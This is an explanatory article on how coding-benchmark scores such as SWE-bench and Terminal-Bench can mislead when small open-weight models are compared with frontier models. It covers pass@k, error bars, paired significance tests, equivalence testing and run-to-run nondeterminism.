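# How benchmark results can mislead when comparing small open-weight models with frontier models on real engineering work

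## What a coding score measures and what it is used to claim

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check for each one. Companies that develop language models publish the share of tasks their models solve, and engineers, buyers and journalists use that number to compare models. In 2026, a model small enough to run on a single workstation matched models available only as hosted services in some of these comparisons. Many engineers who have used both report a clear difference between them. Whether these two observations conflict depends on what the score measures and which models it compares.

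### Small, large and frontier models

An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that anyone can download and run. The hardware it needs depends on its size. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, reduces this to about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A model of up to roughly 40 billion parameters can therefore fit on one workstation, and counts as a small open-weight model.

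The best-known small open-weight models belong to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.6-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B each have 27 billion parameters. The newest small Qwen model has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It therefore needs enough memory for all 35 billion parameters but much less computation than a model that uses them all at once. Google's Gemma4-31B is another small open-weight model.

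Large open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Anyone can download them too, but running them takes a server. Qwen's code repository lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the second name means 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. News that "open models" have caught up is often about models this large, and their results are poor evidence about a model with 27 billion parameters.

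A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and companies usually sell it only as a hosted service. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. A model that qualified in early 2026 may be two generations old by the end of the year.

### One task from start to finish

To build the tasks in *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular public Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran these tests before and after each fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Companies now mostly quote scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers checked.

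In an invented task of this type, a user of a large Python project files an issue reporting that its date-reading function rejects 29 February 2000. The function treats no century year as a leap year, although every fourth one is. The maintainers fixed the bug long ago, so the benchmark's builders create the task by restoring the project to its state just before the fix. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the model receives only this old codebase and the text of the issue.

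A good part of a SWE-bench task is finding the code to change. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines in one or two files. Some tasks are even smaller. Brand and Denain describe a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in which the human fix touched five lines and the issue text already included a possible solution.

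A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it to open files and run tests. This program is called the harness, though some sources call it a "scaffold" or "agent". Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, describes its central loop, in which the harness calls the model, receives a proposed action, carries it out or refuses it, returns the result and determines whether to continue. For the date fault, the model might first request a search for the word "February". The harness would run the search and return the matching lines. The model might then request one of the files, propose a changed condition, and perhaps write a small check for the harness to run. The text of these exchanges accumulates, and when it gets too long, the harness selects parts to shorten or drop. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is finished or the harness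 reaches a limit on time, steps or length. An attempt is one run of this loop by one model in one harness on one task.

The attempt produces a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The grader is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench, it applies the patch to the old codebase and runs tests that the model never received. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and must now pass, such as one that requires 29 February 2000 to be a valid date. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, such as one that requires 29 February 1900 to be an error. The second kind catches a patch that simply deletes the check on the day of the month. Each SWE-bench task has at least one test of the first kind, and Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 of the second kind.

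A patch either passes or fails, with no partial credit. One that fixes the fault but breaks a single function covered by the tests scores the same as an empty patch. No person reads the code, so a clumsy patch that passes every test scores the same as an elegant one.

Terminal-Bench, the other benchmark that matters here, has the same structure but covers a wider range of jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a container (an isolated environment in which the model can work) and a test script. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, from training a model to administering a system, according to Vals AI, a company that tests models. Epoch AI lists results for pairs of model and harness because the harness can change the result.

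### From attempts to a percentage

The usual headline score is the share of tasks a model solves in one run, which is a single pass through the benchmark with one attempt at each task. This score estimates pass@1, the expected share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. Because models generate text partly at random, a second run rarely gives the same score, so careful testers average several runs.

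Two other measures look at repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that a model makes m attempts at a task, with m at least as large as k, and c of them succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, estimate the first measure as

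pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. The same way of counting gives the second measure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Averaging over the tasks then gives the figure for the benchmark.

If three of five attempts succeed, the estimate of pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%. Five attempts form ten different pairs. One pair consists of the two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. Estimating pass@2 by putting 60% into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 84%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that their formula requires the attempts to be independent of one another. Attempts are not independent if an agent reads the notes from its previous try.

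The choice of measure can change a score a great deal. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. An engineer has no such oracle and must read the candidates. For someone who wants to hand over a routine job without checking the result, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is more relevant, but it is much less common in release announcements.

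Two models with the same pass@1 can also behave very differently. One might solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and never solve the rest, while another has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both score 60%. Over two attempts, the steady model has a pass@2 (at least one success) and a pass^2 (two successes) of 60%, while the erratic one has 84% and 36%. An engineer would soon learn which tasks to give the steady model, but would have to check everything the erratic one produced, because its past results wouldn't show which tasks it would solve next.

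### Two models at 59 per cent

Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team reported in its April 2026 release post, *Qwen3.6-27B*, that the new model scored 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic reported 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its system card, the technical document released with the model. Both companies also published the settings they used.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 59.3% | 59.1% |
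| Tester | Alibaba | Anthropic |
| Harness | Terminus-2 | Terminus-2 |
| Runs averaged | 5 | 5 |
| Time limit | 3 hours | the benchmark's standard limits |
| Processors and memory | 32 processors, 48 GB | the benchmark's standard amount, with a ceiling at three times that |

This comparison is clean by the standards of published ones, because both models were tested on the same tasks, with the same harness and the same number of runs. Five runs of 89 tasks make 445 attempts. If Alibaba's runs covered all 89 tasks, as Anthropic's did, the two percentages correspond to 264 and 263 successes. That difference of one success is far inside the error bars of either score.

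Readers still have to put this comparison together from two companies' documents. Neither company tested the two models side by side, and the limits on time and hardware differ. It is also unclear how much Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before acting, because Anthropic's results table has "default thinking" while the accompanying text has no thinking budget. Qwen compared its model with a different Claude model, Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, a page that reproduces Qwen's results table, lists both Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B at 59.3%. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6 lists Opus 4.5 at 59.8%. The two published scores for Opus 4.5 therefore differ by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two models in the tie.

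The result also depends on which two models are compared. Gemma4-31B, a slightly larger open-weight model than Qwen3.6-27B, scored 42.9% in Qwen's table, so the tie does not hold for small models in general. Sonnet is the cheaper line in Anthropic's range, and Anthropic's table lists its own Opus 4.6 at 65.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 64.7%. Depending on the pair chosen, the same benchmark could have shown a gap between small and frontier models in early 2026 of six points or of more than twenty.

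Newer models have since replaced both. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 and Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Qwen's model card lists Qwen3.8-27B at 73.0% on the revised Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June (Axios, *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work*, 2026) and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) uses another version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and reports 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3% for Sonnet 5.

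A more recent comparison shows the same pattern. Sukhareva quotes 74.6% for Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, less than two points above Qwen3.8-27B, though the two scores come from different harnesses. The older tie is still better to study because both models were run in the same harness and the same number of times.

### Equal scores, equal ability, equal usefulness

People use a tie like this to support three claims of very different strength.

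The weakest claim is that the two models scored equally on these 89 tasks. This is hardly in dispute as a record of what the two companies measured, but equal scores do not imply that the models solved the same tasks. An early example comes from SWE-bench, which also compared a small open-weight model with a frontier model of its day. When Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the files that the human fix had changed, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and their own 13-billion-parameter SWE-Llama solved 91. They called the two comparable, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved, or about 38 of the 91.

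A stronger claim is that the models are equally good at tasks of this kind, including those not in the benchmark. This inference from a sample can fail because the sample is too small, or the runs too variable, to reveal a real difference. It can also fail because the measurement is biased, for example if one model had a longer time limit, the tests rejected correct work, or one model's training data included the tasks and their solutions. More runs would reduce some of the chance variation but would not remove the bias.

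Buyers and engineers mostly want to know whether the models are equally useful at work, which requires a further inference from benchmark scores. Brand and Denain observe that SWE-bench Verified selects for clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, which is not "the messy reality most engineers face in their day-to-day work". An engineer's request is often vague, somebody has to review and maintain the resulting code, and a wrong answer wastes time even when the next attempt is right. Two models that are truly equal on benchmark tasks could therefore differ in how useful they are at work.

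Developers' contrary experience is evidence about usefulness, but it is weak evidence too. Sukhareva reports that many people on X found the small Qwen nowhere near the frontier, but says such anecdotes are poor evaluation data. People who post them know which model they are using and what they paid for it, and they seldom give both models the same job. They may still be right about usefulness, which a tie on 89 tasks doesn't measure, but their impressions can't show that the score was wrong.

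When a small model and a frontier model tie on a coding benchmark, the first thing to check is chance, because noise can hide a real gap and a difference smaller than the noise needs no further explanation. The next is systematic error from the harness, the machine, faulty tests, or public tasks that may have been in the models' training data. The last is how benchmark tasks differ from real work, since that difference would remain even if the measurement were perfect.

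## How much chance there is in a score from few tasks

A model that solves 30 of 50 benchmark tasks would probably not solve exactly 30 of another 50 tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. People want to know what share of that population the model would solve, and the published score is only an estimate of it. The likely size of the error depends on the number of tasks and on the score.

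### The standard error of a pass rate

Call the true share p, and count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The average outcome is then p. A success lies 1 − p above this average and occurs with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

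SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed score instead. In large samples, the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share about 95% of the time, so the simple 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Tasks solved | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 15.5 points | ±30 points (30% to 90%) | 31% to 83% |
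| 30 of 50 | 6.9 points | ±14 points (46% to 74%) | 46% to 72% |
| 53 of 89 | 5.2 points | ±10 points (49% to 70%) | 49% to 69% |
| 300 of 500 | 2.2 points | ±4 points (56% to 64%) | 56% to 64% |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

The simple interval assumes that scores scatter around the truth in a bell curve, an assumption that fails badly for very small n. A model that solves 10 of 10 tasks gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. At 9 of 10, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. With so few tasks, the score can take only a few values, its distribution is lopsided near 0% and 100%, and the standard error is calculated from an unreliable score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), named after the central limit theorem behind the bell curve, argues against this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few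 hundred tasks. It also found that the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed tasks, did poorly.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, includes two older intervals that work better. The Wilson interval contains every true share p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p and not from the score. For an observed score s and z = 1.96, its ends are

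[ s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 successes in 10 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is more cautious. Its lower end is 69%, the true success rate at which a model would solve all ten tasks only 2.5% of the time. For scores near 60% on 50 or more tasks, the simple normal-approximation interval is close enough.

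On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.1%. If each model had made one attempt at each of the 89 tasks, each score would have a standard error of 5.2 points, or a margin of error of about ±10 points. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference would be √(5.2² + 5.2²), or 7.4 points. The 0.2-point gap would then be compatible with a true lead of about 14 points for either model.

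Intervals this wide occur in practice. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model, which solved 60 and 73 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 95% interval for this gain of nearly 15 points runs from 1.8 to 26.8. On the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the number solved rose from 439 to 474, a gain of 4.8 points with an interval from −0.2 to 9.7. Pooling five separate task sets gave a gain of 7.0 points, with a narrower interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

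Newer benchmarks are no larger than earlier ones. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, and its two leading frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score 34.4% and 33.8%. A single run at that level has a margin of error of about ±11 points.

### Two sources of chance

Alibaba and Anthropic each averaged five runs, so ±10 points overstates the uncertainty in their scores. How much the extra runs help depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

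Task-sampling noise arises because the benchmark holds these tasks and not others of the same kind. Run-to-run noise arises because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i, and K the number of runs. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of the average score into these two parts:

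Var(score) = [ Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/K ] / n

Var(pᵢ) measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task. E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed task. Only the run-to-run term is divided by K, so repeating runs reduces that term but not the task term. Adding tasks reduces both. When K = 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p), so the single-run standard error already includes run-to-run noise.

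The two models described earlier, one steady and one erratic, both score 60% on 100 tasks. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 4.9 points. After five runs, the erratic model's standard error has fallen to 2.2 points, but the steady model's is still 4.9 because its later runs only repeat the first.

Most models lie between these extremes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution closely describes how the chance of success varies across questions. Under that distribution, half the variance of a single-run score comes from the choice of tasks and half from the runs. If this holds for Terminal-Bench, averaging five runs leaves 60% of the single-run variance, and each of the two tied scores has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave about ±7.

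Treating the 445 attempts as independent tasks would give a margin of error of less than ±5 points, which is too narrow. Miller warns against treating them this way because attempts at the same task share its difficulty.

Whether task-sampling noise matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that two models do equally well on these 89 tasks, only run-to-run noise counts. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test with a published list of questions. If the claim is that the models are equally good at tasks of this kind, both kinds of noise count. Wang therefore objects that the confidence intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench include only run-to-run noise. The objection is sound for anyone choosing a model, because they need to know how well it will do on tasks outside the benchmark.

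Testers can also make runs more alike by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but this doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature the model always picks its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the choice of tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

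### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models take the same tasks, some of the luck affects both scores. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference between them barely changes. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models' results on each task.

Suppose that models A and B each make one attempt at the same 50 tasks:

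| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 24 | 8 |
| A fails | 3 | 15 |

A solves 32 of 50 tasks and B solves 27, so A leads by 10 percentage points. They get the same result on 39 tasks, so the only evidence about which is better comes from the other 11, of which A solves 8 and B solves 3.

The exact McNemar test assumes that the models are equally good, so each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is then the chance that 11 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3. Of the 2¹¹, or 2,048, equally likely sequences of tosses, 165 contain exactly 8 heads, 55 contain 9, 11 contain 10, and one contains 11. That makes 232 sequences with at least 8 heads and, by symmetry, 232 with at least 8 tails, so the p-value is 464/2,048, or about 0.23. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven nearly a quarter of the time, so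 the 10-point lead is weak evidence that A is better.

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. With 11 disagreements, a split of 9 to 2 is not significant (p ≈ 0.07), but 10 to 1 is. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, point out that the smallest significant result is six disagreements, all in favour of the same model, because five out of five gives p = 0.0625. In a single run of a 50-task benchmark, a model must therefore lead by at least six tasks, or 12 points, for the difference to be significant under this test.

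The test can also be applied to Jimenez and colleagues' early comparison of a small open-weight model, SWE-Llama, with a frontier model, Claude 2. Claude 2 solved about 72 tasks that SWE-Llama failed, and SWE-Llama solved about 53 that Claude 2 failed, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The benchmark had more than two thousand tasks, but both models failed nearly all of them, so Claude 2's lead could still be due to chance.

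The top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solve mostly the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the 30 highest entries as of July 2026, each a model in a harness. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours differed significantly. Neighbours' total scores differed by a median of one task, although their results differed on a median of 61 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Removing the tasks that the top entries all solve or all fail would spread out the percentages but would not help to separate the entries, because the paired test already ignores those tasks.

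Calculating a single p-value requires one outcome per task from each model. When there are several runs per task, Miller recommends averaging each model's results on each task, subtracting one model's average from the other's, and calculating the standard error from these differences. Both methods require results for individual tasks, so two companies' headline percentages, such as 59.3% and 59.1%, are not enough.

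### How many tasks a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gap, and study designers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, this requires the true gap δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true gap must be another 0.84 above that threshold for 80% of measured gaps to exceed it.

In a paired comparison, the difference on each task is +1, −1 or 0. Its variance is D − δ², where D is the share of tasks on which the models disagree. For small gaps δ² is negligible, so the standard error of the difference is about √(D/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

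n ≈ 7.84 · D/δ²

When two models disagree on 30% of tasks (D = 0.3), reliably detecting a gap of 20 points takes about 60 tasks, a gap of 10 points about 235, and a gap of 5 points about 940. One run of 89 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, and one run of 500 tasks only gaps of about 7 or more. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 6.3 points above Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the two disagreed on 30% of tasks, a single run would need about 590 tasks to detect that gap reliably.

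The formula is rough for small samples, but it agrees well with a simulation by Srinivasan and Menzies. They studied 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Most runs used hosted models that were at or near the frontier in 2025, and a few used large open-weight models from DeepSeek. Given the disagreements they observed, a true gap had to reach 20.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The best run, which cost $170.78, scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, but the difference was not statistically significant.

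Confirming very small gaps between models takes an impractical number of tasks. Liu and colleagues calculated how many tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified it would take to make the gaps between neighbouring top-ranked models statistically significant. Leaving out exact ties, the median was about 26,000.

Running each task several times can partly make up for having few tasks. In Miller's version of the formula, the variance that D represents comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from differences between runs of the same task, and the second part is divided by the number of runs. In an example with 198 questions and assumed variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs would lower it only a little further, because they don't reduce the variance between tasks.

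### How large the noise is between real pairs of models

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The total noise in a paired comparison turned out to be quite predictable. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

If the models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large. Under the rule, D in the task-count formula is about p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a score of 60%, so detecting a 5-point gap would take about 750 tasks. At scores of about 75%, the rule implies disagreement on roughly 19% of tasks, but the median for the neighbouring models that Liu and colleagues studied was 12%.

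Wang also found that the run-to-run part of the paired noise is usually larger than the task part. Models that score about equally well tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the task part. Run-to-run noise does not cancel, because each model's luck on a given attempt is its own. Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, the 164 short Python problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, for models that score about 50%:

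| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

These gaps are thresholds for an observed difference. To detect a true gap with 80% power, it would have to be about 40% larger.

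The benefit was even greater when Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The task part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the run part. One training run led by 1.7 standard errors on single attempts, which is not significant, but by 3.5 when Wang averaged results over five successive checkpoints.

A small open-weight model and a frontier model have less in common than two versions of the same model, so the saving for such a pair is probably smaller. Wang's SWE-bench leaderboard data also include only one attempt per task, so they show the total noise for those models but not its two parts. Wang notes that distilled models are an exception, which could matter here. Developers train these models on the output of other models, often larger ones, and their chance of solving a given task tends to be further from 0% or 100% than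 that of other models with the same score. More of their variance therefore comes from differences between runs, so averaging over several runs reduces their noise more.

### Related tasks

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If several tasks come from the same source, a model that does well on one will often do well on the others, so together they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks would.

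Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on tests outside coding. DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and the correct standard error was three times the simple one. For MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems translated into several languages, the correct figure was nearly twice the simple one. For a third test, RACE-H, the difference was only 10%. The correction adds up how strongly results from the same group move together:

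SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the result on task i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different tasks in the same group, counting each pair in both orders.

Two projects supply 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of its 500 tasks, 231 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 from SymPy, according to *Pairing Matters* (2026). With groups this large, even a correlation of 0.01 between the results of tasks from the same project would make the standard error about one and a half times as large. At a score of 60%, the margin of error would grow from ±4 points to ±6. The actual correlation may be higher or lower.

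A comparison between two models can mislead if one model's advantage is concentrated in certain projects. A model with unusually thorough training on Django could gain on 231 tasks at once, and its lead would be weak evidence about other codebases. *RealSWE* (2026) guards against this by drawing whole repositories at random, not single tasks, when calculating its intervals. For SWE-bench Verified, which has only 12 projects, this correction is itself uncertain. It also matters less to someone who works only on those projects. But for an engineer who wants to know how a model will perform on a private codebase, 500 tasks from 12 projects are a much smaller sample than they appear to be.

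### The best of many scores

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, because choosing the top model selects for luck as well as ability. An average score doesn't have this bias on its own.

Suppose ten equally good models, each with a true success rate of 60%, attempt the same 50 tasks once. Some of the luck is common to all ten and does not affect their ranking. Under Wang's rule, the luck particular to each model has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 67.5%. Its expected score on new tasks would still be 60%.

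Chance especially affects leaderboards with few tasks and single runs. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard that uses 50 of the 500 Verified tasks, lists 33 combinations of model and harness, 31 of them run only once. Its leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a high reasoning setting, scored 72%, which is probably somewhat more than it would score on another 50 tasks.

Selecting which results to report can favour either side of a comparison. Claims that a small model has caught up often start from the best-performing small model and its best benchmark. Alibaba Cloud's results for Qwen3.6-27B include ten rows of scores for coding agents. Qwen3.6-27B ties with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, leads on three other rows and trails on six, including all three versions of SWE-bench in the table, where it is 3.6 to 6.2 points behind. Someone who quotes only the Terminal-Bench row has picked one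 of the small model's better results, even if every number in the table is correct. A frontier company can do the same by announcing only the benchmarks its model leads.

Comparing many pairs of models also makes false findings more likely, because at the 5% level about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will appear significant by chance. The Holm correction compensates by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified and found 194 significant differences without the correction and 41 with it.

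Statistically significant results from small benchmarks also tend to exaggerate the gap between models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research by Card and colleagues documenting this for language benchmarks. On 50 tasks, only an observed lead of 12 points or more can pass the exact McNemar test. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will show a gap more than twice that size.

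### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Small benchmarks often fail to show a significant difference between two models, and people often take this to mean that the models are equal. In the worked example, A led B by 10 points with a p-value of 0.23, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −3 to 23 points. The data are compatible with no difference and also with a lead of more than 20 points, which engineers would notice.

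Showing that two models perform equally well takes a different test. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin. Testers usually use a 90% interval because this matches running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

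Srinivasan and Menzies applied both standards to their 48 SWE-bench tasks. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 40% of the pairs did not differ significantly, but only 4.8% of all pairs had a 90% interval within ±10 points. So for most of the pairs without a significant difference, the data also could not establish equality, even within that generous margin.

Showing that two models perform about equally well takes about as many tasks as showing a gap between them. If two models have the same true success rate but get different results on 30% of tasks, it takes about 1,030 tasks, with one attempt each, to show with 80% power that their rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. Showing that they are within 10 points takes about 260.

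How much chance there is in the difference between the scores of Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on how far the models succeed on the same tasks, which the two companies have not published. The following estimates assume that Wang's curve describes both models, that the tasks are independent and that five runs cover all 89 tasks. If the models have the same chance of success on every task, the 90% interval for their difference is about ±4 points. If one model's results don't help predict the other's, it is about ±9. As far as chance is concerned, the scores can therefore support a claim that the two models are within 10 points of each other on tasks of this kind, but a claim that they are within 5 points would need the task-by-task results.

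## Why identical runs give different results

A language model's results vary from run to run, even though its parameters are fixed after training and running it is just arithmetic. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words at random. The rest comes from rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is, and from the tools and networks that an agent uses.

### Random choice of words

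A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws the next token at random from this distribution. T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

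A single different token can change the rest of an attempt, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. In a coding agent, a different token can also change a command, which then returns different results for the model to work from.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Two runs on the same prompt often produce different text even with no random draw, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and every token score depends on sums over thousands of numbers.

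These rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered the same question twice at temperature 0. Where the answers first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the software chose "have". Near-ties are common in reasoning models, and their long chains of thought give them many chances to diverge.

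Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and short programming problems. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). One reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On easy programming problems, the standard deviations ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points in BF16 and were below 0.4 in 32-bit.

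Computing in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory and time required. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 108 gigabytes instead of 54, which is too much for many workstations. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores parameters in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. It takes 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation. Averaging over more runs also reduces the variation. When they sampled at a positive temperature in BF16, the reasoning model's standard deviation across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up to 0.4 with 64.

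Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives results that are identical down to the last bit, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers. But a server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size varies, and the fastest way to divide a sum among the processor's cores depends on that size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

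The company tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

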